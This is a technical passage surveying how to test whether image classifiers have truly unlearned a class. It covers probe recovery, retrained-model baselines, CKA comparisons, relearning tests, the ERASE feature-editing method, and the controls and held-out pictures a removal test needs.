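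In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the network on a few images of the target class and counts the passes until accuracy on that class reaches a threshold, such as 90%. The tester must also report accuracy on the retained classes, because a network that labels everything as the target would reach the threshold too.

### Recovery on CIFAR-10

The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, as percentages averaged over ten removals, each of a different class. "SVD" is Kodge and colleagues' singular-value method.

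| Network | Target, own head | Target, linear probe | Target, nearest centre | Retained, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SalUn | 0 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| Random labelling | 0 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 | 89.7 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 74.8 | 55.3 | 91.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 0 | 67.1 | 52.0 | 92.1 |
| SVD | 0 | 61.8 | 34.5 | 90.4 |
| Retrained | 0 | 77.4 | 47.1 | 90.5 |

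After SalUn, the network's own head recognised none of the target pictures, but a new head recognised 92.6% of them, almost as many as in the original network. Random labelling gave nearly the same result. Gao and colleagues tracked random labelling as it removed airplanes, and found that output accuracy on airplanes fell to almost zero within the first few steps, while probe accuracy hardly changed throughout.

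### Why changing the head is enough

Gao and colleagues base their proof on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. In its full form, the features of each class shrink onto their mean, the head's weights for that class point towards that mean, and the class means are equally far apart.

They assume that the original network has collapsed in this way and that unlearning does not move the class means. They then work out which head weights minimise a version of NegGrad that also trains on the retained classes and penalises large weights. If μₜ is the target's mean, measured from the average of all the means, the result is

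- for the target: wₜ = −(1 − γ)μₜ
- for each retained class i: wᵢ proportional to αμᵢ + βμₜ

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The target's weights now point directly away from its own pictures, while the other classes' weights shift slightly towards them.

An example with three classes shows the effect. The class means are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Before unlearning, each class's weights equal its mean. Suppose that after unlearning, the target's weights are −0.8μₜ and each retained class's weights are 0.9μᵢ + 0.3μₜ.

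| Picture | Score for Tibetan terrier | Score for Lhasa Apso | Score for school bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan terrier, before | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tibetan terrier, after | −0.8 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Lhasa Apso, before | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lhasa Apso, after | 0.4 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

After the change, the network never labels a Tibetan terrier correctly, but it still labels every Lhasa Apso correctly. The features are unchanged, so a probe or a nearest-centre test would recover the breed perfectly. The theory cannot explain why a real network would label a Tibetan terrier "Lhasa Apso" rather than "school bus", because full collapse puts all classes equally far apart.

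Measurements on real networks fit the argument. After unlearning, the head's weights for the target class had turned away from that class's mean, while the weights for the retained classes still pointed towards theirs. When Gao and colleagues restricted SalUn to the head on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% on the target and 93.4% on the retained classes, compared with 0% and 93.2% when SalUn could change the whole network. Fine-tuning the head on the retained classes, with no unlearning objective, also reduced accuracy on the target to 0%.

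Changing only the head did not always match full unlearning. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB left 5.0% accuracy on the target when it changed only the head and 0.2% when it changed the whole model. The low probe scores after NegGrad+ and SVD show that both algorithms changed the features considerably, not only the head.

### The retrained model as a control

A probe on the retrained model recognised 77.4% of the target pictures, although that model's training included no pictures of the class. Therefore, only the 15-point difference between this score and SalUn's 92.6% might be evidence that something survived from the original training.

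On CIFAR-100, the probe recognised 85.2% of target pictures from the retrained model's features and 75.0% from the original's. These are averages over five target classes, with standard deviations of 5.9 and 11.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But there is no sign that leaving a class out of training made it harder to recognise.

One possible reason for the higher score is that a network's features are tidier for pictures it trained on than for new ones. The original model trained on the target pictures used to fit the probe, so the probe learns from tidier features than those it is tested on. The retrained model has seen no pictures of the target, so the probe's training and test features are alike.

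Cai and colleagues found that this kind of recovery is general, using linear probes on retrained models in 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of removed classes. In the settings they plotted, recovery rose as retraining progressed and was higher where the original model was more accurate on the retained classes. In one CIFAR-100 setting, a probe on a retrained ResNet-18 recognised 75.5% of target pictures, compared with 4.6% for a probe on an untrained network of the same design. The recognition therefore comes from features that the network learned for other classes, not from the network design or the probe alone.

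Retraining a face recogniser that has a frozen feature extractor changes only the head. In one such recogniser, a probe identified 98.9% of pictures of a deleted person, the same percentage as before the deletion.

How to interpret probe accuracy therefore depends on the goal of removal. Suppose that a probe recognises 80% of Tibetan terriers after an edit. If the goal is to delete the influence of the training pictures, the tester needs to compare that score with the same probe's score on a retrained model. If the retrained model also scores 80%, there is no reason to think that the edit left anything behind, but if it scores 30%, there is good reason to think so. If the goal is to make the breed unrecognisable, the edit has failed whatever the retrained model scores, and a retrained model that scores 80% has failed too.

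### Subtracting the retrained model's score

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, turn this comparison into a measure called the forgetting gap:

forgetting gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned model − probe accuracy on the retrained model

Their probe only has to tell target pictures from all others. They studied vertical federated learning, in which several parties hold different parts of each example and send features to a party that holds the labels, so outsiders do receive features. Some methods that passed output tests had gaps of up to 15.4 points. Probe accuracy exceeded 96% on several datasets after whole classes were removed, but was about 50%, no better than chance, after randomly chosen examples were removed. This difference is as expected, since randomly chosen examples have no common appearance for a probe to find.

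The same subtraction on Gao and colleagues' results gives a less clear pattern. The table shows each network's probe accuracy on the target minus the retrained model's, in percentage points.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.7 | −10.2 | +14.4 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | −7.4 | +9.2 |
| Random labelling | +15.1 | −6.2 | +11.6 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | −11.6 | +14.8 |
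| SCRUB | −2.6 | −12.8 | +9.6 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | −18.0 | +11.6 |
| SVD | −15.6 | −18.2 | +14.0 |

On CIFAR-100, the original network has a gap of −10.2 points, so a test that required only a gap of zero or less would pass this unedited network. Some of this gap is probably noise, because the retrained model's score on Tiny ImageNet averages five classes with 50 test pictures each and has a standard deviation of 16.9 points. A positive gap is useful evidence when it is large compared with this variation. A zero or negative gap does not show that the training pictures' influence is gone, particularly if the original network's gap is no higher. An edit can also lower the score by damaging the features in general.

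### Similarity to ten retrained models

A comparison with one retrained model ignores how much retrained models differ from one another. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without airplanes, each from a different random seed, and used the spread among them as the standard for comparison.

They compared features with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The individual entries of two networks' feature vectors do not correspond, so comparing them one by one would be meaningless. CKA instead compares which pictures each network treats as similar. For each network, the tester subtracts the average feature vector and lists the dot products between the features of every pair of pictures. With the two lists arranged as matrices K and L,

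CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. A value of 1 means that the networks arrange the pictures identically, apart from rotation and scale.

Pairs of retrained models had CKA between 0.777 and 0.836 on pictures of airplanes, and between 0.914 and 0.936 on the retained classes. The table compares several networks with these retrained models. Amnesiac is a form of random labelling, and POUR-P projects the target's direction out of the final features. Accuracies are in per cent.

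| Network | Target, own head | Target, linear probe | CKA, target pictures | CKA, retained pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Another retrained model | 0 | 45.1 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 74.7 | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 0.627 | 0.915 |

To allow for the small number of retrained models, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten models 10,000 times and recomputed the range each time. They counted a network as different from retraining if it fell outside at least 95% of the ranges. On airplane pictures, all seven unlearning methods they tested produced networks that differed from retraining by this measure, while the additional retrained model, which served as a check on the procedure, did not. This is good evidence that none of the methods reproduced retraining,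 even though most brought output accuracy on airplanes to zero.

CKA is weak evidence about what anyone could recover. Of the unlearned networks in the table, POUR-P had the highest CKA but also the highest probe accuracy. SCRUB had a lower CKA than the original network, but its probe accuracy almost exactly matched the retrained model's. CKA summarises all the similarities among the pictures at once, while a probe needs only one direction that separates the target. Yong and colleagues also treat the test as one-sided, so falling inside the range would not show that a network had forgotten.

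### Relearning from five pictures

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on five pictures of airplanes until they recognised at least 90% of airplanes in the test set.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
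| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Models treated with SSD or POUR-D, a method related to POUR-P that involves training, recovered sooner than any retrained model and with less damage to the other classes. This suggests that something from the original training survived, possibly in the head rather than the features. SSD only shrinks weights, so the head may keep part of its old pattern for airplanes, while a retrained head has only learned to keep the airplane score low.

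SCRUB only appeared to recover quickly. Its accuracy on the retained classes was 0%, so the network had probably come to label almost everything "airplane". Amnesiac never reached the threshold, although a linear probe recognised 74.7% of airplanes from its features. The probe learned from all the labelled training pictures, whereas relearning used only five and could disturb the features. A failed relearning test is therefore poor evidence that the class is gone.

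### Removing 100 to 300 classes from ImageNet

Kim and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 and compared its features with those of a retrained model. Retraining took more than three days (4,667 minutes). They used CKA to measure how similar the features were on pictures from other datasets, including Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in 65 classes. They also tested whether the features remained useful for a new task by labelling each Office-Home picture according to a vote among the five pictures with the most similar features.

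Pseudo-labelling, one of the algorithms compared, relabels each target picture with the retained label that the original network scored highest, then trains on the new labels. DUCK moves each target picture's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class.

| Network | Removed classes, test accuracy | Retained classes, test accuracy | CKA with the retrained model | Accuracy on Office-Home |
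|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 76.5% | 0.898 | 80.3% |
| Retrained | 0% | 75.6% | 1 | 77.3% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 76.9% | 0.916 | 80.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 74.5% | 0.907 | 79.8% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 65.7% | 0.689 | 74.7% |
| SalUn | 9.3% | 19.1% | 0.097 | 38.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.3% | 0.083 | 29.7% |

Pseudo-labelling took only 30 minutes and its output looks almost perfect, but it brought the network's features only slightly closer to those of the retrained network. The CKA between the two rose from 0.898 to 0.916, about a sixth of the distance to 1. SalUn and gradient ascent, which used no retained pictures in this test, ruined the features for every purpose.

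Kim and colleagues combine the two feature measures into one score, (1 − gap in accuracy on new tasks) × CKA, averaged over three datasets. Pseudo-labelling scores 0.84 and DUCK 0.85. The original model would score about 0.81 by the same formula, more than SCRUB's 0.60, so a method's score is informative only when compared with the original's.

Every algorithm left the network's features more similar to the original's than to the retrained model's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the unlearned networks started from the original's weights and the retrained network started from random ones. Even two retrained networks would not have a CKA of 1 with each other. More directly, several of the algorithms produced similar features and accuracy scores whether they were run on the whole network or only on the final layer. The mechanism that Gao and colleagues describe therefore seems to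 operate on ImageNet too.

Removing random classes is also an easy test, because similar classes usually remain and a retrained network can learn nearly the same features from them. Kim and colleagues therefore made the test harder by removing the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the dataset used for testing. This made the retrained model differ more from the original. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high while their feature scores fell. Removing all dogs and testing on dog pictures would likewise reveal more than removing only the Tibetan terrier.

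### Relearning without any pictures

A probe trained on labelled target pictures might build a new detector for the class instead of finding an old one. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid this by using no pictures at all. Their procedure needs the unlearned network's weights and the name of the missing class:

1. Generate random feature vectors and pass them through the head.
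2. For each retained class, collect a large number of vectors that the head assigns to it, and rank them by the head's confidence.
3. Keep the most confident ones under that class's label, and relabel the least confident ones as the target.
4. Train the head on these vectors with the rest of the network frozen.
5. Measure accuracy on real test pictures.

The least confident vectors lie near the boundaries between classes. Pictures of a removed class often end up there too, because none of the remaining labels fits them well. The procedure can work without imitating real target features, as long as the relabelled vectors shift the head in roughly the right direction.

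The table gives a ResNet-18's average accuracy on the target class, in per cent. The second column gives results for an older attack that repairs the head with five real pictures of the target class. DELETE trains the network to copy the original model's predictions with the target class masked out.

| Network | CIFAR-10, five pictures | CIFAR-10, no pictures | CIFAR-100, no pictures | Tiny ImageNet, no pictures |
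|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.5 | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| SCRUB | 1.4 | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 44.4 | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Random labelling | 41.5 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 49.6 |
| DELETE | 75.9 | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |

Even here, the retrained model recovers a third or more of the target pictures, so success without pictures does not prove that anything was left behind. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract its result. Their relearning score combines the gain on the target, G, with the share of performance kept on the retained classes, K, which is 1 minus any accuracy lost there:

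RS = 2KG / (K + G)

In the CIFAR-10 test, SalUn's accuracy on the target rose from 8.4% to 80.9%, and its accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94.2% to 89.6%. With G = 0.725 and K = 0.954, its score is 0.82. The retrained model's averages give a score of 0.49, and SalUn's excess of 0.33 over that is much stronger evidence of leftover influence than the 0.82 alone.

The published summary makes the excess look larger than it usually is, because it gives the highest value over ten target classes instead of the average. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's average recovery was 11 points below the retrained model's, but its highest excess was still +0.08. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB's average recovery was about the same as the retrained model's, and its highest excess was +0.12. Dehghani and colleagues chose the maximum to describe the worst case. The maximum is useful for finding a vulnerable class, but not for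 judging whether an algorithm typically leaves more behind than retraining does.

### Conflicting figures for the same algorithm

Probe accuracy for the same algorithm and dataset can differ by about 30 percentage points. The table compares accuracy on the target (%) in two studies that trained linear probes on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Gao and colleagues | Minus retrained | Yong and colleagues | Minus retrained |
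|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.4 | – | 45.1 | – |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | −2.6 | 46.0 | +0.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | +7.9 | 54.2 | +9.0 |

The two studies used different protocols. Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten classes and tested on new pictures. Yong and colleagues removed only airplanes and started from networks pretrained on CIFAR-100. They trained the probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate and appear to have tested it on the training pictures. Their probe on the retrained model was 98.3% accurate on the retained classes, against 90.5% in the other study, so it may have favoured those classes and recognised fewer airplanes as a result.

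That preference can greatly change a probe's score. Suppose a probe gives each picture a target score, which averages 3 on target pictures and 0 on others, with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. If the probe labels everything above 1.5 as the target, it recognises 93% of target pictures and wrongly accepts 7% of the others. With a cut-off of 4, it recognises only 16% and accepts almost none of the others, though the features are just as informative. If one picture in ten is a target, the cut-off with the fewest total errors is about 2.2, at which the probe recognises 78% of target pictures. A probe that stops training early could end up with a cut-off far from that value.

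Subtracting the retrained model's score removes most of the disagreement between the studies, because each study tested both of its networks with the same probe. The agreement on UNSIR may be partly coincidence, since UNSIR left Yong and colleagues' network with 27.6% accuracy on the retained classes.

SalUn's results depend heavily on its settings as well as on the probe. Gao and colleagues ran it for three passes at a low learning rate, which changed the head's answers but apparently changed the features little. In the ImageNet test, SalUn ran without retained pictures and destroyed the features. A low probe score for SalUn could therefore mean a stronger removal, a generally damaged network or a poorly trained probe. Measuring accuracy on the retained classes, with both the old head and the new one, helps distinguish these explanations.

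The comparison with retraining is also inconclusive for SalUn. The evidence that SalUn leaves more of the concept in the model than retraining does is fairly strong for CIFAR-10 and weak elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's recovery exceeded the retrained model's by 15 points with Gao and colleagues' probe and by 48 in Dehghani and colleagues' test without pictures. On CIFAR-100, it was lower than the retrained model's in both studies. On Tiny ImageNet, where the two studies used different networks, it was 9 points higher in Gao and colleagues' study and 17 points lower in Dehghani and colleagues'.

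### Tying the head to the features

If unlearning algorithms succeed by misaligning the head with the features, one remedy is to stop them from training the head. Gao and colleagues set the head's weights to the class means, which they recompute before each pass through the data. They freeze the head during the pass, so the algorithm can lower the target's score only by changing the features.

With this change, UNSIR's probe accuracy on the target in CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, far below the retrained model's 77.4%. Accuracy on the retained classes stayed at 91.8%, but the model's own head now recognised 12.9% of target pictures, up from 0.5%. The change worked poorly with SalUn, where the probe still recognised 84.7% of target pictures and the model's own head 78.1%. Changing features is harder than changing a head, and some algorithms hardly manage it in a few passes.

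### Moving the target onto retained classes

Cai and colleagues' method for editing released features, ERASE (erasure by self knowledge), disguises each target picture as a member of a retained class. It works in four steps:

1. Remove every component of the features that the head does not use. This leaves the class scores unchanged, but probes could otherwise find the target in those components.
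2. If the head's answer is the target class, choose a retained class at random. Store the choice, so that the same picture always gets the same class.
3. Move the features from the target's distribution to that of the chosen class.
4. Push the features along the head's weights for the chosen class until the head is almost certain of it. Other pictures get the same push towards their own predicted class.

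The third step has to match the spread of the chosen class as well as its mean. Suppose there is only one feature, and Tibetan terriers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while school buses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A terrier with the value 5 is one standard deviation above its class mean, so ERASE gives it the value 11, one standard deviation above the mean for buses. Shifting only the mean would give 13, a value that almost no bus has. With many features, a matrix rescales them and also matches their correlations.

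Basic ERASE estimates the retained classes' means and spreads from the head's weights, the target pictures and two overall statistics stored in advance. The ERASE-M version uses a stored mean and covariance for every class, or a more detailed summary where there are enough pictures.

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on what any classifier could recover, including a nonlinear one. Let π be the share of target pictures sent to a given retained class. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their edited features and that class's real ones, which is the average of log(q/p) over the edited pictures, where q and p are the two densities at each picture's features. If all classes are equally common and the head gives every edited picture its chosen label, the best possible classifier recognises at most this fraction of them:

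D / (π − 1 − log π)

This is because real members of the chosen class greatly outnumber the disguised pictures. With 100 classes and one removed, only one target picture in 99 goes to each retained class. "Tibetan terrier" is the better guess only at points in the feature space where the edited terriers' density is at least 99 times that of the real members. If D is small, few edited pictures can lie at such points. With π = 1/99, the denominator is 3.61, so a divergence of 0.1 limits recovery to 2.8%. With ten classes, the same divergence would allow up to 7.6%.

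The table gives accuracy on the target in per cent, averaged over 21 classification settings. The nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

| Features | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1 | 82.7 |
| Retrained | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| LEACE | 22.8 | 71.0 |
| ERASE | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.09 |

LEACE, which equalises class means, hid much of the target from linear probes but little from nonlinear ones. ERASE hid it from both while keeping the retained classes readable. On CIFAR-100 with one class removed, a linear probe on ERASE's features correctly classified none of the target images and 78.6% of the retained ones. ERASE made the target far less recognisable than retraining does.

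A detector can often tell when basic ERASE has edited a picture. Cai and colleagues removed 20 classes from CIFAR-100, then trained detectors to tell pictures in those classes from all others. The AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random picture from a removed class above a random one from a retained class, was 90.4% for ERASE and 50.4% for ERASE-M, where random guessing gives 50%. When only one class has been removed, detecting that a picture was edited in effect identifies its class. ERASE-M avoids this problem, but only if the service stored the statistics for every class before the deletion request.

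Disguising the target with random labels also makes the classifier's answers less sensible. A retrained model would probably call a Tibetan terrier a Lhasa Apso, while ERASE is as likely to call it a school bus as a Lhasa Apso. A Lhasa Apso that the original network mistook for a Tibetan terrier also gets a random label, although the network's second choice would often have been right. But random labels keep the target's pictures from all being assigned to one similar breed, which would ruin that label's precision.

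ERASE keeps most, but not all, of the features' accuracy on new tasks, such as recognising people who were not in the training data. Because it leaves the network's weights unchanged, it does not protect against anyone who obtains them.

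## Controls and held-out probes for a removal test

Controls help rule out other explanations for the results of a removal test. For example, a probe that finds Tibetan terriers in an edited network may have learned the breed from its own training pictures, and a neighbouring breed may lose accuracy simply because the edit disturbed the network. Researchers developed many of these controls for language models, but they work for image classifiers with a few changes.

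### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether high probe accuracy shows that features contain some information, or only that the probe is good at learning. They trained probes on a language model's features to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. They argued that a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising the label of each word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

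selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network also scored well on random labels, its 97.3% may not reflect what the features contain. Limiting the network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels.

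*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that features can still carry information about random labels. If the features identify the word, they also determine its random label, so high control accuracy may come from the features. In that study, the probe that looked least selective by this measure looked most selective by another.

The closest thing photographs have to a repeated word is a group of pictures with something in common, such as a setting or a photo shoot. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to grouped data, and one of its controls shuffles the real labels within each group. Suppose 60% of the Tibetan terriers but 10% of the other dogs were photographed in a show ring. Shuffling the breed labels among the show-ring pictures, and separately among the rest, keeps the link between breed and background, but a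 picture's label no longer depends on which dog is in it. A probe trained on the shuffled labels shows how well the background alone predicts the breed.

### Random directions and edits of equal size

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. Any large edit might cause such a loss, so they also measured the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Without this control, one could mistake a drop in accuracy for evidence that the model relied on the erased property.

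Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with methods that change the representations less. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any edit. Elazar and colleagues used INLP. Mean projection removes one direction per class, given by a difference between means.

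| Erased property | Method | Projections | After the targeted edit | After random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Basic part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Grammatical role | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
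| Basic part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, random projections did more damage than the targeted edit. BERT's feature vectors have only 768 entries, so 765 random projections leave almost nothing of them. The 85-point loss in the first row is therefore no evidence that BERT used grammatical roles. The smaller losses after mean projection are much better evidence, and LEACE gave similar results.

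One random edit is not enough. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results from random directions varied so much that a single draw could lead to a false claim that a feature was irrelevant. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses 500 random directions and computes

p = (n + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of random edits and n is the number that did at least as much damage as the real one. With 500 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.002. At least 19 draws are needed to reach 0.05.

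Two edits that remove the same number of directions can also differ in size. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions carried between 1.6% and 4.8% of the features' variance, while random ones averaged less than 0.3%, so removing a random direction was a much smaller change. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) solves this by adding randomly chosen units to the control edit until it changes the network's internal values by about as much as the real edit does. The shuffled changes in Kousar and Zia's block ablations match the size exactly. Kousar and Zia averaged ten shuffles per block because two equally valid shuffles could differ in damage by more than the effect they wanted to measure.

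Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether an edit removed more than intended. They gave BERT the erased label back as an extra input and retrained its last layer. After they removed detailed parts of speech, this raised accuracy from 12.3% to 92.7%, so the missing label explained most of the damage. For grammatical roles, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the edit had probably removed other information too. A tester could similarly add a "Tibetan terrier: yes or no" input to an edited classifier and refit the head. If the classifier still recognized Lhasa Apsos less accurately than the original network given the same input and training, the edit would have removed more than the breed label.

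### Directions learned from random pictures

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which tests whether an image classifier's answers depend on a concept such as "striped". TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures, and takes the direction that separates them. It then computes the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the score for "zebra".

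A random set of pictures also produces a direction, so finding a direction for a concept does not show that the network represents it. The researchers therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison, and kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly from 50%. Even an average close to 50% can pass this test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an average of 52% over 500 runs is more than four standard errors above 50%. For a removal test, a better control is to erase directions learned from random sets of pictures and check that this affects the target much less than the real edit does.

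### Dividing the pictures

A test for removing the Tibetan terrier needs four separate sets of pictures.

| Set | Use | Problem if it overlaps with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Edit set | Find channels or directions, or train the network to unlearn | The edit may work only on these pictures |
| Tuning set | Choose the edit's strength and the neighbour breeds | The chosen setting looks better than it is |
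| Readout set | Train the probes and run the relearning tests | The edit may have changed the features of its own pictures in unusual ways |
| Scoring set | Measure recognition and damage once | Every result becomes too favourable or too noisy to interpret |

ImageNet has enough training pictures for the first three. *Pelee* (2018) reports 150,466 training pictures for 120 breeds, or about 1,250 each. The 50 validation pictures per breed can serve as the scoring set if nobody has used them for tuning.

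Pictures of the same dog or from the same photo shoot should stay in the same set, because otherwise a probe could recognise the dog without recognising the breed. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes an ImageNet validation picture labelled "Australian terrier" for which six of the ten most similar training pictures showed the same dog. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a count of 797 validation pictures with exact copies in the training set. Duplication is worse in the CIFAR datasets, where *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training set for 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 10% of CIFAR-100 test pictures.

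*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, used a duplicate detector to find pictures in each test set that resembled training pictures, then compared accuracy with and without them. A removal test could likewise report recognition of the target with and without such pictures.

### Choosing the neighbours before the edit

The tester should write down the neighbour breeds before making the edit. A reasonable main list is the five classes that the original network most often confuses with the Tibetan terrier on the tuning pictures. If there are too few confusions to rank five classes, the tester can fill the remaining places with the classes whose average features are closest to the terrier's.

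Choosing which breeds to report after seeing which lost the most accuracy would exaggerate the damage. Suppose an edit does no real harm, but 4% of each breed's pictures change from right to wrong by chance and another 4% change from wrong to right. With 50 pictures per breed, the worst of the other 117 breeds would still appear to lose about 10 percentage points of accuracy.

Removing a concept can also damage classes that look nothing like the target, so the tester should plot the change in accuracy for all 999 retained classes and use new pictures to check any surprising drop.

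### The controls for one breed

The table lists controls for removing the Tibetan terrier. Each should use the same pictures and probe settings as the real edit.

| Control | Expected result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| An edit of zero strength | Same answers as the original network | The test software itself changes the network |
| At least 100 edits of random channels or directions, matched in size | The network still recognises most Tibetan terriers | The size of the disturbance may explain the removal |
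| The same method aimed at another breed, such as the Siberian husky | The network loses huskies and keeps Tibetan terriers | The method damages recognition of dogs in general |
| The target's bias set to minus one million | Zero forget accuracy, unchanged probe results, and no loss for neighbours | The test software has an error |
| The original network | A new probe recognises the breed easily | The probe is too weak to detect a breed that is present |
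| Several retrained models | Their results form a range for comparison | A wide range means that the comparison can detect only large differences |
| One more retrained model, left out of that range | It usually falls within the range | The range is too narrow, or the training runs differ |
| An untrained network | A probe does little better than chance | The probe can learn the breed without trained features |
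| A probe with breed labels shuffled within each setting | It does little better than chance | The background gives the breed away |

The negative-bias baseline also sets a minimum standard for the edit. If both give the same probe results, the edit has removed no more of the concept from the features than blocking a label would.

Removing another breed is an especially useful control for class unlearning, which has no list of channels to replace with random ones. The control runs the same algorithm for the same number of steps on a similar number of pictures, so only the target changes. Removing a distant breed tests whether the method harms recognition of dogs in general, while removing a close one, such as the Lhasa Apso, tests whether the network can lose one long-coated breed without losing the rest.

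### Held-out pictures

Stanford Dogs is unsuitable as a source of new pictures for testing an ImageNet classifier. Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues explain in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* that they downloaded its 20,580 pictures from ImageNet. *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* (2017) confirms that ImageNet contains the whole collection, so its researchers removed all 120 dog classes before training their networks.

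In *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014) removed from ImageNet's training set the Stanford Dogs pictures that they used for validation and testing. Accuracy on Stanford Dogs was 3% lower than after training on the full set. They had removed only about 7% of ImageNet's dog pictures, so most of the difference probably arose because the test pictures were no longer in the training set.

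In a removal test, the overlap could make an edit look better in two ways. Some of the Tibetan terrier pictures would have been used to make the edit, which makes low forget accuracy easier to achieve. The network would also have trained on the neighbours' pictures, which can hide damage, as it did for the couches in Dolgova and Stich's experiments.

Several kinds of new picture are worth testing:

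- **Other photographers.** ImageNetV2 is a newer test set that imitates the original. According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), its makers removed near-duplicates of the original test pictures. It has only ten pictures per class, so the tester will need to collect more.
- **Sketches.** The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch lack much of the colour and texture of photographs, so they show whether recognition survives through shape.
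- **Crops.** Separate pictures of the head, coat and legs can reveal a cue that the edit missed. An edit that removes the coat's contribution may leave the head recognisable.
- **Mixed scenes.** A Tibetan terrier may stand far from the camera or beside a Lhasa Apso. The edit may miss a small dog, or it may suppress the Lhasa Apso's score because a Tibetan terrier is also present.

The original network has to be tested on the same pictures. If it recognises only 30% of the sketches, a fall to zero is weaker evidence than a fall from 80% to zero. This makes ImageNet-A a poor choice. According to *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022), its makers selected pictures that a ResNet-50 often misclassifies. It also covers only 200 classes.

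### Held-out readouts

A readout is held out only if it played no part in designing or tuning the edit. A linear probe is therefore not held out for LEACE, which is designed to defeat linear classifiers, or for DAMP, which uses linear probes to set the strength of its edits. Both need tests with other kinds of readout.

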